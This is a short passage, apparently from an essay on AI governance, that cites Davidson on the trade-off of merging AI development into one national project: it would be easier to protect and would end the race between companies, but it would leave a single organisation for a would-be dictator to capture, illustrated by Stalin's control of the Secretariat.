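Some of these aims conflict. Davidson notes that people have proposed merging AI development into a single national project, which would be easier to protect from foreign spies and would end the race between companies. It would also leave only one organisation for a would-be dictator to capture. Stalin needed to control only the Secretariat, because it handled the party's appointments.
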